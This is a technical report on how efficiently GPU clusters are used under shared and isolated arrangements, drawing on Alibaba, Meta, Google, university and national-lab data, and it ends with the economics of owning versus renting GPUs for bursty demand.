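GPUs that answer users' requests are easier to share than GPUs that train models, because each request is short. Most of the thousands of language models on Alibaba Cloud's marketplace receive few requests. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a sample of 779 models in which 94 percent of the models received only 1.35 percent of the requests but took up 17.7 percent of about 30,000 GPUs.

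AlpaServe, a research system from 2023, had already applied statistical multiplexing to this problem. It spread models over a shared group of GPUs, so that a burst of requests for one model could use GPUs that the other models had left idle. Memory limits this sharing, because a model's weights must be in a GPU's memory before the model can answer. The models in Alibaba's workloads averaged 25 gigabytes of weights, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes can hold two or three of them at a time.

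Operators can get around this limit by loading a model only when a request arrives and removing it afterward. This works less well than one might expect, because answers take a long time to generate. If each of M models receives λ requests per second, arriving at random, and a request takes T seconds to serve, the average number of models with at least one request in progress is

active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

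Alibaba's rarely used models each received about 0.037 requests per second, or one every 27 seconds, and each request took about 17 seconds. Nearly half of the models were therefore active at any time. A hundred of them would occupy more than 45 GPUs while receiving fewer than four requests per second in total.

Aegaeon, a system built by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba, switches a GPU from one model to another in the middle of an answer. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a GPU can usually produce tokens faster than the service's targets require. Alibaba's targets were ten seconds for the first token and a tenth of a second for each later one. Aegaeon lets one model run ahead of this schedule, then pauses it and gives the GPU to another model. The first model's user keeps receiving tokens already generated and should not notice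 the pause.

To switch models, the system copies the paused model's working memory of the conversation out of the GPU, clears the space, loads the next model's weights, and restores that model's working memory. Without improvements, this could take tens of seconds. Xiang and colleagues cut the time by up to 97 percent, to less than a second, by reusing parts of the software that had restarted at every switch, managing memory directly, and loading the next model in advance. They also use separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers, because the two tasks have different deadlines.

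On a test system of 16 GPUs, Aegaeon served up to 70 models while meeting its deadlines for at least 90 percent of tokens. Xiang and colleagues describe this as seven models per GPU, but they count only the ten GPUs that wrote answers, and the figure across all 16 is about 4.4. The advantage depends on users tolerating a short delay. With tighter deadlines of two seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, Aegaeon no longer beat a system that keeps its models permanently loaded.

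The best-known result comes from Alibaba's own service. After Alibaba adopted Aegaeon, the number of GPUs running 47 models fell by 82 percent, from 1,192 to 213. Average GPU utilization was 48 percent over a 70-hour period, compared with 13 to 34 percent on individual GPU setups before the change. The team observed no missed service targets or disruptions in that period. According to Alibaba Cloud (2025), the core technologies now run in its marketplace.

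Most of the reduction probably came from merging the reserves that Alibaba had kept separately for each model's peaks and failures, which is the saving that the headroom formula describes. Twenty-eight of the models fit on one GPU each and 19 needed four, so a single copy of every model would take 104 GPUs. The old fleet had room for more than eleven copies of every model, and the new one has room for about two. Putting many models on one GPU therefore can't explain the whole reduction.

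An 82 percent saving is possible only because these models were so rarely used. A GPU serving a popular model can process many users' requests together because they all use the same weights. Xiang and colleagues put the achievable rate at several requests per second per GPU, compared with fewer than 0.2 for the rarely used models. A developer that serves one main model to millions of people already pools their requests on the same machines. It still needs spare capacity for bursts of demand, which Xiang and colleagues also observed for popular models, but it doesn't have hundreds of nearly idle copies to merge.

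The reduction across Alibaba's whole fleet would also be much smaller than 82 percent. If the 82 percent reduction applied to every GPU that the rarely used models took up in the sample, the fleet of 30,000 GPUs would shrink by roughly 15 percent.

The several models that Aegaeon requires can all belong to one company. A developer with dozens of older, test and specialized models could use the same method inside its own perimeter if the security rules let those models share a machine. However, Alibaba's 213 GPUs were spread over more than one region, whereas a developer with several enclaves would need a separate pool in each.

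### Meta's move from team-owned machines to shared pools

Teams at Meta, then called Facebook, used to run their work on separate pools of machines, often with hardware customized for one purpose. *Twine*, by Tang, Yu and colleagues, describes how the company moved this work into one large shared pool. Meta started the pool in 2013, but few teams joined until it improved the software and restarted the effort in 2018. Meta (2020) reported that the pool's share of the fleet grew from 15 percent in January 2019 to 56 percent in October 2020. Meta expected the share to reach about 85 percent by early 2022 and planned to put the rest of the fleet in a shared pool for storage.

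A team in the shared pool has a quota instead of a fixed set of machines. If its quota is 2,000 machines and its jobs currently need 500, the software can assign the other 1,500 elsewhere. Meta can also spread each job over more buildings, which lets it keep fewer machines in reserve against power failures.

Tang and colleagues report that when Meta replaced the hardware in a cluster in 2016, under the old arrangement, the owners of thousands of jobs first had to move them elsewhere. Half of the moves were done within about a week, but the slowest took 87 days, and a large part of the cluster sat idle in the meantime. In the shared pool, software moves the jobs. Replacing hardware in an isolated cluster with only one owner would mean waiting for fewer people, but there might be nowhere to move their jobs.

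In announcing the project, Meta also reported savings of 18 percent in power and 17 percent in cost, which it attributed to its use of small, power-efficient machines rather than to pooling.

Some of Meta's teams stayed out of the shared pool, though no security rule required it. According to Meta's *Containerizing ZooKeeper with Twine*, the scheduler may remove a service from a machine at any time and erase anything it leaves behind, and the service's owners have no special privileges on the hardware. Teams that could not accept these terms got private pools. A large company therefore has some unshared capacity before it builds any isolated cluster, and it shouldn't count that capacity as a loss from isolation.

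Meta went further and pooled its AI training GPUs across regions. Its researchers used to choose a region themselves, then upload their training data and run their jobs there. Popular regions built up long queues while others had spare machines. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that high-priority jobs in the most overloaded region required 2.63 times as many GPUs as the region had. After Meta began to place the data automatically, the highest ratio of high-priority demand to supply in any region fell to 0.98, so every region had enough GPUs for its high-priority jobs.

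MAST, the scheduler that now assigns these jobs across Meta's regions, achieved an average allocation rate of 98 percent for GPU machines over two weeks. This rate does not measure how active the devices were. It was high partly because MAST pools machines across regions, and partly because Meta's teams may submit extra low-priority jobs beyond their quotas, so a job is nearly always waiting for a free GPU. An isolated developer with a long enough list of useful experiments might come close to 98 percent.

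A simulation in the same paper comes closer to a controlled comparison. It replayed eight hours of real jobs under two schedulers. MAST compares every suitable region before placing each job. The alternative sends each job to whichever region has the least demand relative to its supply and keeps it there. Under MAST, the share of jobs that missed their service targets never rose above 1.3 percent. Under the alternative, half of the high-priority jobs missed theirs at busy times. A high-priority job often has to displace a less important one, and the alternative could send it to a region where this wasn't possible.

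Both schedulers ran the same work on the same machines, so the difference between them appears as delay. Choudhury and colleagues do not estimate how many extra GPUs would remove that delay, or how many GPUs MAST has saved. Separate enclaves would be more restricted than the simulated regions if protected data or weights tied each job to one site, because the simple rule in the simulation could choose the region with the most room when a job arrived.

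Meta achieves this flexibility by copying data between regions. Its software moves hundreds of petabytes every day so that many jobs can run in any of several places. A developer could stock each enclave with the same training data in advance, but RAND's monthly cap on outgoing data at SL5 would prevent the developer from rebalancing the data as Meta does.

Meta also divides its own fleet, keeping AI training in different clusters from its other work. Training jobs run best on machines that are close together, while online services should be spread out so that one failure can't stop them all. Software revises the boundaries regularly, for example every 30 minutes, and reassigns machines to wherever they are needed. This lets Meta separate the two kinds of work and still avoid most of the idle capacity that fixed boundaries would create.

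### Slowdowns from sharing a machine

All these savings would be smaller if jobs ran more slowly next to other people's jobs. Two programs on the same chip compete for memory bandwidth and for space in the cache, a small store of fast memory. A shared fleet might then need extra machines to make up for the lost speed, and an isolated cluster would need fewer than a simple count suggests.

Verma and colleagues measured how sharing machines affected the number of processor cycles that programs at Google needed per instruction. If that number doubles, a program limited by the processor takes twice as long. In a week's sample of about 12,000 production tasks, each additional task on a machine slowed the others by 0.3 percent. Programs in shared cells needed about 3 percent more cycles per instruction than those in a few dedicated cells.

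That comparison may be unfair because the dedicated cells ran different programs, so the team also measured the speed of Borg's own agent, a small program that runs on every machine in both kinds of cell. It ran 1.19 times as fast in the dedicated cells. This figure is probably too high, since it gives extra weight to lightly loaded machines.

Verma and colleagues conclude that sharing is worthwhile even at the higher figure. The margin can be narrow, though. The table shows the number of machines needed after separation divided by the speed gained, assuming that processor time is the only limit.

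| Separation tested on Borg | Extra machines, ignoring slowdown | With a 3% slowdown from sharing | With a 19% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and other work, low end | 20% | 17% | 1% |
| Production and other work, high end | 30% | 26% | 9% |
| Private cells for large users, high end | 150% | 143% | 110% |

The last column is close to a worst case for sharing. A slower processor does not use up memory or disk space any faster, so part of the saving remains however large the slowdown. Separate cells would also run many tasks on each machine, and those tasks would still slow one another.

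Interference can also lower utilization by leading users to request more capacity than they need. In Borg's early years, some Google users did this just to keep other tasks off their machines, and a few asked for dedicated machines or cells. Google responded with stricter limits on what each task could use.

Some Nvidia GPUs offer a stronger form of separation, because they can be split into as many as seven parts, each with its own processors and memory. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared running seven copies of the same program at once on one H100 GPU with running them one after another, each using the whole chip. Sharing the chip completed about 1.4 times as much work in the same time, on average across the programs and sharing methods tested.

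The gain depended on how much of the chip a program could use alone. A fluid simulation and a database search, which had left most of the chip's processors idle, did about 2.4 and 2.5 times as much work when the chip was divided into seven equal parts. Two programs that already used the processors well did up to 5 percent less. This division also leaves 15 percent of the chip's processors unused.

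Jobs on separate parts of a GPU can still slow each other down because they share its power. Training one copy of a small language model on a whole GPU drew 500 to 650 watts. Training seven copies at once, each with its own processors and memory, reached the GPU's 700-watt limit, and the GPU periodically slowed all of them down.

Schieffer and colleagues tested a single GPU, with programs small enough to fit in an eighth of its memory. A frontier model fills many whole GPUs, and its developer would rarely share one with another customer, even in a public cloud. Moving to an isolated cluster would therefore do little to reduce on-chip interference for that developer. The move could still bring some speed gain if other customers' traffic had been slowing the network between the developer's servers. Neither Google's cycle counts nor a test on one GPU would detect that slowdown.

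## How busy are real GPU clusters?

Google ran its separation tests on CPU clusters, so evidence from working GPU clusters would be useful. One way to estimate the loss is to subtract the utilization of dedicated clusters from that of shared ones, using figures of the same kind. Published rates range from 5 percent at some sites to about 95 percent at others, but much of that gap arises because some figures measure allocation rates and others measure device activity or model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

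### Alibaba's internal fleet

The largest public record of a GPU cluster comes from Alibaba. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) covers six months of 2025 on 155,410 GPUs, which 81 Alibaba departments rent from a central service. About 55 percent of the workload is answering live requests, 22 percent is running models on batches of data, and 20 percent is training. The record leaves out the initial training of Alibaba's largest models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters.

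Departments pay more for high-priority jobs, which keep their GPUs until they finish. The scheduler can evict a low-priority job when a high-priority job needs the machine. High-priority jobs held 68 percent of the fleet's GPU capacity on average, and low-priority jobs brought the allocation rate to 93 percent.

Li and colleagues credit their scheduling system with raising the rate from 68 to 93 percent. But both figures describe the same fleet over the same months, so this is not a before-and-after test. Without a discount, some departments might have paid full price for the same jobs, and others might not have run them.

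The two rates give a rough estimate of how many more GPUs Alibaba would need if it separated the two kinds of work. For every 100 GPUs in the fleet, low-priority jobs occupy 25. On their own machines, at an allocation rate of 93 percent, they would need about 27. The high-priority jobs would still need the original 100, because they would leave as much capacity unused as they do now. The fleet would therefore grow by about 27 percent, which is within the 20 to 30 percent that Google found when it simulated separating production jobs from batch jobs.

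All this sharing happens inside one company, so an isolated developer with a similar mix of work could do the same within its perimeter.

The rates also vary a lot between chips. High-priority jobs held 87 percent of the capacity of the A10, a mid-range Nvidia chip, but only 55 percent for the more powerful H800 and 43 percent for a chip from another vendor that the paper calls XPU-A. Departments had avoided XPU-A because generative models ran on it at only 80 percent of their speed on a comparable Nvidia chip. High-priority demand for XPU-A rose 2.5-fold after Alibaba's engineers improved the software.

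More than 99 percent of jobs specify a chip model, so a job waiting for an H800 can't use an idle XPU-A. A developer that buys only one kind of chip for its isolated cluster would avoid this problem.

### Idle GPUs that no job can use

Some of Alibaba's GPUs stood idle because no waiting job could use them. If one job takes two GPUs in an eight-GPU server, a job that needs all eight cannot use the other six. Li and colleagues call these GPUs stranded. A server can also run out of CPU cores, which prepare data for the GPUs, while some of its GPUs are still free.

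The share of idle GPUs that the next job cannot use depends on the resources it requires. It was 5 percent for a job requiring one GPU and eight CPU cores, and 28 percent for a job requiring eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores.

Jobs that span many servers also need a fast network between them. At Alibaba, each access switch (the first network switch that a server connects to) serves roughly 256 to 512 GPUs. In a test of a common data exchange between GPUs, keeping them all under one switch increased bandwidth by 27 percent, so users often require this placement. The fleet had enough free H20 chips for 32 jobs of 128 GPUs each if the jobs could spread across switches, but for only 17 if each had to stay under one. For jobs of 256 GPUs, the number dropped from 15 to 4. No switch had enough free A100 chips for a job of either size.

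These losses come from mixing jobs that need different amounts of hardware, and have little to do with whether customers share the cluster. A dedicated cluster has no stranded GPUs if every job takes complete servers, and a developer that plans its data center around one large training run can reserve neighboring machines for it. If that developer also ran thousands of small experiments, it would have the same problem as Alibaba. Alibaba reduces the problem by moving running jobs onto fewer servers, which cut the number of partly filled servers by 20 percent in a replay of two months of records. The reduction would probably be larger if users had not marked 40 percent of tasks as too important to move.

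Users also leave some GPUs idle on purpose, telling Li and colleagues that they reserve extras for daily peaks, special events and taking over when another site fails. Alibaba pays them a rebate if they mark these GPUs as "standby" and let low-priority jobs use them temporarily. Users offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and low-priority jobs used about 90 percent of the standby time on average. The arrangement works because users can get their GPUs back quickly, with evicting a low-priority job taking 13 seconds on average.

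### What allocated GPUs are doing

Although jobs held 93 percent of Alibaba's GPU capacity, median device activity among the jobs that answer live requests was only 6 percent.

Much of the unused capacity would be hard to give to anyone else. Generative models in this group used 5 percent of the GPU's processing capacity but filled 94 percent of its memory, so a second model would not fit. (Li and colleagues also report a median activity of 26 percent for Alibaba's own Qwen language models, which is hard to reconcile with the 5 percent figure.) Older kinds of models, such as those that recommend products, used only 20 percent of the memory and could share a GPU, but their owners rarely allow it because another model's work might delay responses.

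GPU activity on university clusters can be low even when people are waiting for machines. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) measured activity on a research cluster of 319 GPUs every tenth of a second for ten days in fall 2024. About 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs, 95 percent of them for a single GPU. Half of the single-GPU jobs averaged less than 5 percent activity.

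That figure overstates the waste, because a test that crashes after 30 seconds counts as much as a job that runs for a week. About 14 percent of jobs never used their GPU and ended within a minute, but they took only 0.02 percent of the reserved time. Average activity across the entire cluster was 29 percent, which is a better guide to how much capacity went unused.

The median single-GPU job waited nearly two hours to start, and the median multi-GPU job waited two days. Bad estimates of running time made the queue worse, because schedulers use them to decide which small job will fit into a gap before a large one starts. Only about a fifth of jobs ran for between half and twice the time their owners had requested, and a third hit their time limit.

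Sheinberg and colleagues also explain why two operators can report very different "GPU utilization" for the same chip. The popular tool nvidia-smi measures the share of time in which any program is running on the GPU. An A100 has 108 processing units, and a program that occupies only one of them can register as 100 percent in nvidia-smi. The finer counters the team used would show about 1 percent.

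A more recent study looked at when allocated GPUs are idle. For Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, the starting point was electricity, since a GPU with a program loaded draws a lot of power even when it is doing nothing. They recorded 756 GPUs in an academic cluster every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the allocated GPUs spent their time as follows:

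- 24 percent with no program loaded, for example while a job downloaded a large model
- 15 percent with a program loaded but almost no activity
- 61 percent active

The 61 percent figure counts a GPU as active whenever its processing units or memory were more than 5 percent busy, and it also counts pauses shorter than five seconds. A GPU at 6 percent activity all day would count as active all day, so this figure can't be compared with the 29 percent in the older study.

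About half of the idle periods followed a transfer of data between the GPU and the rest of its server, and another 17 percent followed traffic to storage over the network. Lei and colleagues infer that the programs were probably waiting for data. Most of these waits would also occur in an isolated cluster. Model downloads are a possible exception, because the job would have to load its model from storage inside the perimeter, which could be faster if someone had already copied the files there.

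Older records are a poor guide to today's clusters. In a 2023 record from Shanghai AI Laboratory, 93 percent of jobs were short evaluations. The median job lasted two minutes, compared with five hours in Alibaba's 2025 fleet. On an earlier Alibaba platform, users requested less than a tenth of a GPU for more than three quarters of tasks. Packing small tasks onto one GPU was an obvious way to save machines then, but Alibaba's users now rarely share a GPU.

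### Fixed quotas and hoarding

Some GPUs are idle because a rule reserves them for someone who doesn't need them at the moment. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a university cluster whose managers had divided 219 GPUs among 12 groups, each with a fixed monthly quota. Over one week, average device activity was 19.8 percent.

The groups submitted most of their jobs during the day. A burst of work could exhaust a group's quota and leave its remaining jobs in the queue while GPUs elsewhere in the cluster were idle. At night, few new jobs arrived to use the free machines. The short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, though most of them ran for less than half an hour.

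These quotas resemble a set of very small isolated clusters, averaging about 18 GPUs each. Pooling theory predicts heavy losses at that size, but the quotas can't explain the whole 19.8 percent, because activity also depends on how well each program uses its GPU, and the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues measured reached only 29 percent. Quotas also differ from isolated clusters in that a manager can lend one group's quota to another by changing a setting, whereas moving capacity between two enclaves may require moving the servers.

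People also take GPUs they don't need. *Operational Strategies for Non-Disruptive Scheduling Transitions in Production HPC Systems* (2026) describes three jobs at a scientific computing center that occupied a GPU server over five days and barely used its GPUs. The jobs' owners had chosen machines that would let them start quickly, and the rules did not discourage running CPU work on a GPU server.

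Public cloud customers have a stronger reason to hold on to GPUs, because another customer may take any they release. Cast AI's *Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) attributes the most widely quoted low figure, an average GPU utilization of 5 percent in company clusters, partly to this hoarding. Cast AI sells software that reduces cloud bills, so it benefits if readers believe waste is common.

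Cast AI's sample consists of clusters on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds that run Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning programs to machines. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) reports 23,000 clusters. The GPU data cover January 2025 to April 2026. Cast AI collected them before the clusters' owners switched on its automation. These owners had come to a vendor for help with waste, so they were probably more wasteful than average.

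The 5 percent appears to measure device activity, since Cast AI interprets it as companies having 20 times the GPU capacity that their programs consume. It can't be an ordinary allocation rate. Elsewhere in the report, Cast AI describes a cluster whose "GPU utilization" rose from about 100 percent to between 200 and 300 percent after several programs began sharing each GPU. A chip can't be active more than 100 percent of the time, so that figure must measure something else, probably the number of GPUs that programs requested per GPU installed.

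Some customers had far higher utilization. One organization averaged 49 percent on its H200s and 30 percent on its H100s, and a single cluster of 136 H200s sustained 49 percent. A large AI developer is probably more like the owner of that cluster than like a company that keeps one GPU running for occasional requests. Cast AI also found that utilization varied widely within a day, which suggests that customers rent enough GPUs for their peak demand and keep them all day.

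### The claims about xAI

Widespread reports that the most advanced AI developers use less than 10 percent of their GPUs seem to stem from an internal memo at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and that its MFU had been about 11 percent in recent weeks, according to a person who saw the figure in the memo. A researcher at a rival company told the site that 11 percent was appallingly low, but that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 percent.

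The number then changed as others repeated it. The introduction to *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, an episode of the technical podcast Latent Space, mentions that xAI "could be" running at an MFU below 10 percent. The Chinese business site Huxiu picked up the remark in *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* ("Everyone Says Computing Power Is Short, Yet 90% of AI Chips Are 'Wasted'?", 2026). Huxiu attributed it to the podcast's guest, replaced MFU with "GPU utilization", and said that 90 percent of the computing power was sitting idle.

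We can't tell from an MFU of 11 percent how many of xAI's chips had no work, because The Information doesn't say which hours the memo counted. If the memo counted only the hours when training jobs were running, every one of xAI's GPUs could have been allocated around the clock. If it counted all the chips at all times, and jobs reached 40 percent MFU while they ran, the chips would have been running them for a little over a quarter of the time. The Information does explain that training is often bursty, and chips would be idle during the quiet periods while researchers study their results.

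The podcast's introduction lists an MFU of about 21 percent for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, and about 46 percent for Google's PaLM from 2022. Ordinary training jobs do worse than these prominent models, even at Nvidia, which makes the chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged an MFU of about 20 percent over two weeks, when 35 to 50 percent would have been healthy. MFU data was available for only about a fifth of the workloads.

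Some of the jobs that reported model FLOPs utilization (MFU) reported the wrong figure. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54 percent, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, but the chips' own counters measured 26 percent. The software overestimated how much arithmetic the model needed because nobody had updated its formula for a new model design. An MFU from a leaked memo may contain the same kind of error.

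Nvidia now estimates MFU directly from the counters. According to the automatic summary of a blog post by NVIDIA (2026), general training of language models averaged 17 percent over 54.8 million GPU-hours, and the best-tuned runs reached 30 to 40 percent. By comparison, xAI's 11 percent is low, but less unusual than the headlines suggested. xAI's figure also has little bearing on isolation, since slow software runs slowly on both shared and dedicated clusters.

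### A national laboratory's supercomputer

Government laboratories have long run large machines for a limited set of users without selling the idle time to the public. One such machine is Polaris, a GPU supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The laboratory's computing facility, ALCF (2025), reports that in 2024 Polaris was available 97.7 percent of the time and its utilization was 94.7 percent.

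Shared research facilities generally define utilization as the share of available machine time in which a job is running, so it is an allocation rate. Jobs occupied about 92.5 percent of all installed hours on Polaris, compared with 73.5 percent at the University of Chicago. Both sites serve academic researchers on shared machines. The University of Chicago runs interruptible jobs in the gaps, but 22 percent of its available GPU-hours still had no job, probably because its queue was sometimes empty or contained nothing that fit the free machines.

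Polaris is only a partial model for an isolated cluster. It serves open science, and the facility that runs it had more than 2,000 users in 2024. Their deadlines are presumably mostly unrelated, unlike those of teams inside a single AI company. A classified supercomputer would be a closer match, because its operators also have to control which people, programs and data may enter. Still, Polaris shows that a site can keep nearly all its machines allocated without a public market for idle hours, if enough users are willing to wait.

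The allocation rate does not measure how long jobs wait. In the earlier queueing example, a cluster of 15 machines was busy 67 percent of the time, and a job had a 10 percent chance of waiting. The cluster's owner could raise the allocation rate to 96 percent, matching the cluster of 1,045 machines, by accepting more jobs. By the Erlang formula, the average wait for a ten-hour job would then rise from 12 minutes to about 14 hours.

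A small isolated cluster can therefore look as efficient as a huge shared one if its users put up with a long queue. Isolation would then slow research instead of leaving machines idle. By contrast, the median wait on Alibaba's fleet is one second, partly because high-priority jobs can evict low-priority ones.

### Shared and dedicated sites side by side

The table groups the main rates by measure. Rates in different groups are not comparable.

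| Measure | Rate | Site and sample | Period | Who uses the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | 94.7% | Polaris supercomputer, Argonne | 2024 | Shared by outside scientists |
| Allocation rate | 93% (68% for high-priority jobs alone) | Alibaba, 155,410 GPUs | Six months of 2025 | Shared by 81 departments of one company |
| Allocation rate | 77.7% of available hours | University of Chicago research cluster | 2026, year to date | Shared by labs and courses |
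| Device activity, average | 29% | University cluster, 319 GPUs | Ten days in fall 2024 | Shared by 12 departments |
| Device activity, average | 19.8% | University cluster, 219 GPUs | One undated week | Shared, with fixed quotas for 12 groups |
| Device activity, average (probable measure) | 5% | Cast AI's sample of company clusters | January 2025 to April 2026 | Public cloud; each cluster serves one company |
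| Device activity, median | 6% | Alibaba's jobs that answer live requests | Six months of 2025 | Shared by departments of one company |
| Allocated time above a low activity threshold | 61% | Academic cluster, 756 GPUs, jobs of two hours or more | February to March 2026 | Shared by researchers |
| MFU | About 20% | Nvidia's internal clusters, about a fifth of workloads | Two undated weeks | Dedicated to one company |
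| MFU | About 11% | xAI, around 500,000 GPUs | A few undated weeks | Dedicated to one company |

These rows can't show how much utilization is lost to isolation. The sites that report allocation rates are all shared in some way, yet their rates differ by 17 percentage points. Both MFU figures come from dedicated fleets, so there is no shared fleet to compare them with. Average device activity is lowest among public cloud customers and much higher at universities, but those groups differ in more than how isolated their clusters are.

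The more plausible explanation is that these sites do different work. Many company clusters answer live requests and need capacity for a peak that may last an hour a day. Academic clusters mostly run jobs that can wait until a machine is free. Skill also differs and can matter a great deal. Within the fleet that NVIDIA measured, the best-tuned training runs did about twice as well as the average one.

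Even in a "shared" public cloud, nobody else can normally use a GPU while a company is renting it, however idle it is. The provider can pool only the GPUs that customers have released, and a customer's own utilization rate doesn't include those. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 GPUs for one busy month and then returns them. Its allocation rate for those GPUs may be close to 100 percent. If it instead has to own them in an isolated cluster and can't find other work for them, the rate over the full year drops to 8 percent. Nobody could have predicted this drop from a survey of the developer's GPUs before the move.

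Anjney Midha, the guest on the podcast, says that an allocation rate of 96 percent should be standard and that most single-tenant clusters fall short of it. He offers no data, and he has an interest in the answer because his company, AMP, pools computing capacity for several AI developers. His standard is also demanding, since neither Polaris nor Alibaba's shared fleet would meet it.

A fair test would run the same jobs under both arrangements, as Google did with Borg, but a simulation would miss changes in how people behave after a move. A developer in the public cloud may hoard GPUs because it fears that a competitor will rent any it gives up. Inside an isolated cluster, a released GPU stays in the company and a manager can order its return, so hoarding might decline. But hoarding could also get worse if each new server has to pass weeks of inspection before it can enter the perimeter,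 because every team would know that more capacity won't arrive soon and have reason to keep what it has.

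## What do burst capacity and spot markets save?

A developer in a public cloud can return GPUs it doesn't need and rent more when it has more work. How much this saves depends on how much the developer's demand varies. The best public evidence comes from services that answer requests with language models.

### How far demand rises above its average

*Hierarchical Prediction-based Management for LMaaS Systems* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 44.1 million requests made over a week to two services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In the service for writing code, the busiest half hour had 3.3 times as many prompt tokens as the average half hour and 35.6 times as many as the quietest. Traffic peaked during working hours and fell at night and on weekends.

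If an operator owned just enough machines for the busiest half hour, it would use 1/3.3, or 30 percent, of them on average. In general,

idle share = 1 − (average demand ÷ peak demand)

The ratio of peak to average demand depends heavily on the service. *JS²* (2026) reports two traces, or logs of real traffic. The Azure trace averaged 152 requests per minute and peaked at 632, while the trace from Alibaba's Qwen models averaged 359 and peaked at 488. The Qwen trace covers only about two hours, so it can't show the difference between day and night.

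Sharing machines across regions can also save money, because regions are busy at different times. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared demand in five regions using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Demand within single regions varied over the day by factors of 2.9 to 33, presumably from the quietest hour to the busiest, while the combined demand varied by a factor of only 1.29. Buying enough machines for the combined peak cost 40.5 percent less than buying enough for each region's own peak.

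| Traffic | Peak ÷ average | Idle share if capacity matches the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Azure code service, half-hour intervals over a week | 3.3 | 70% |
| Azure trace in *JS²*, one-minute intervals | 4.2 | 76% |
| Qwen trace in *JS²*, one-minute intervals over about two hours | 1.4 | 26% |
| WildChat, each of five regions sized separately | about 2.0 | about 50% |
| WildChat, five regions combined | about 1.2 | about 16% |

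The WildChat ratios are estimates based on costs that Xia and colleagues report. Their on-demand price is 2.6 times the price of a three-year reservation, but renting exactly the right number of machines on demand each hour would have cost only 2.2 times as much as reserving enough for the combined peak. Average demand must therefore have been about 84 percent of that peak.

Other services fall within this range. In *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026), the request rate more than tripled between the quiet and busy parts of one day. If it had exactly tripled, with a smooth rise and fall, the peak would have been 1.5 times the average. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) shows a low between 6 and 8 in the morning and a peak between 3 and 4 in the afternoon. By contrast, *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced daily cycle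 in request volume on a marketplace with customers around the world.

Zhang and colleagues also measured much shorter bursts. Within an hour, the busiest 5 percent of seconds carried 9.5 to 18 percent of requests, depending on the type of model and the time of day. An operator doesn't need to own enough machines to handle every such burst immediately, because most requests can wait a second.

Longer swings in demand are harder to absorb. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, followed 6.1 billion requests to one hosting platform from April 2025 to April 2026. Daily volume rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and fall, and then declined. If the platform had bought enough machines for its busiest month, it would still have owned them the following spring, when volume was lower.

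When requests drop, fewer machines may become free than the drop suggests. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied a platform for AI agents with more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6 percent of their daytime level, but GPU utilization fell only from 74.8 to 61.4 percent. One likely reason is that a GPU can look almost as active when it serves a few users as when it serves many. To release machines at night, the operator would have to move the remaining requests onto fewer GPUs.

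None of these traces shows the demand inside an SL5 perimeter, because the draft standard keeps public services outside. The users inside would be the developer's own staff and their AI agents. Staff in one time zone would produce a steep daily peak, but agents could flatten it. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, agents started 36 percent of tasks without a user's prompting, and these tasks were spread more evenly over the day than the others.

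### When to own and when to rent

A developer can own the GPUs it uses most of the time and rent more when it needs them, instead of owning enough for its peak or renting all of them.

Let f be the share of hours in which the developer needs one additional GPU. Owning that GPU costs c per hour, whether or not it has work. Renting one costs r per hour, but only in the hours when the developer uses it, so the average cost is f·r. Owning is cheaper if c is less than f·r, which gives a simple rule:

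own the GPU if f > c/r

Suppose owning a GPU costs $2 an hour, whether or not it is in use, and renting one costs $4. The developer saves money by owning the GPUs it needs more than half the time and renting the rest. It would rent the machines for a training run that takes two months a year, because it needs them only 17 percent of the time.

The tenants in the earlier pooling example each needed 1,000 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 300. Demand exceeds the average half the time, so each tenant should own 1,000 GPUs. It would rent about 120 more on average and pay about $2,480 an hour in total. Owning 1,698 GPUs, enough to cover its demand 99 percent of the time, would cost about $3,400 an hour, or 37 percent more. That would be the cheapest choice only if a rented GPU cost $200 an hour.

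Xia and colleagues report that a server with eight H100 GPUs on Amazon Web Services (AWS) cost $37.56 an hour with a three-year commitment and $98.32 on demand. At those prices, committing was cheaper if the server was needed more than 38 percent of the time. AWS has since lowered its on-demand price. In June 2026, gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Best spot & community GPU prices* (2026) listed it at $6.88 an hour per H100, or about $55 for eight. If the three-year price had stayed the same, the threshold would now be 68 percent.

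The rule assumes the developer can always find a GPU to rent. Let a be the chance that one is available when the developer runs short, and let v be the cost of leaving one GPU-hour of work undone. Each GPU-hour of shortfall then costs a·r + (1 − a)·v on average, which replaces r in the rule. The table is for the same tenant, with v set at $40.

| Chance that a rental is available | Own a GPU if needed more than | GPUs to own | Average hourly cost, including work left undone |
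|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% of hours | 1,000 | $2,480 |
| 90% | 26% of hours | 1,190 | $2,740 |
| 50% | 9% of hours | 1,400 | $3,080 |
| 0% | 5% of hours | 1,490 | $3,240 |

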